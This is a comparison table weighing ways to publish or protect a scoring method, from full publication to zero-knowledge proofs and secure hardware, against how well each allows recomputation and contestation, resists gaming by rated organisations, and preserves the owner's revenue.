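| Arrangement | Recomputation | Rescoring | Contestability | Gaming | Owner's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Anyone | Strong | Easy with test items, harder with sound criteria | Rivals can copy the method but not the name |
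| Confidential review | Reviewer only | Reviewer, on a sample | Weak unless the reviewer hears complaints | No new opportunities | Protected, minus the fee |
| Frozen versions | Owner or reviewer | Owner or reviewer | Shows whether a new method moved a score | No new opportunities | Protected |
| Delayed publication | Anyone, but late | Anyone, but late, if the evidence is public | Too late for many decisions | Old weights hint at new ones | Mostly protected |
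| Commitment | Only after opening | No | Exposes weights changed after sealing | No new opportunities until opening | Protected |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone can verify the sum | No | Exposes a wrong sum | Clients who pool scores may find the weights | Protected, at little cost |
| Secure hardware | Anyone with the signed record can verify the run | Only a model's scoring, by rerunning it | Exposes a wrong rubric or altered files | No new opportunities unless keys leak | Protected, minus legal and set-up costs |
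| Public criteria, closed tools | No | Partly, by hand | Good on what a criterion means | Test items stay safe | Owner sells the tools and the name |
| Disclosure to rated organisations | Each company, for its own score | Each company, for its own score | Strong when a score is too low | Clients see every cheap improvement | Depends on clients keeping the secret |
| Weights set by users | Anyone | Only if the evidence is public | Strong on weights | No fixed weights to aim at | Owner sells the scores, not a ranking |
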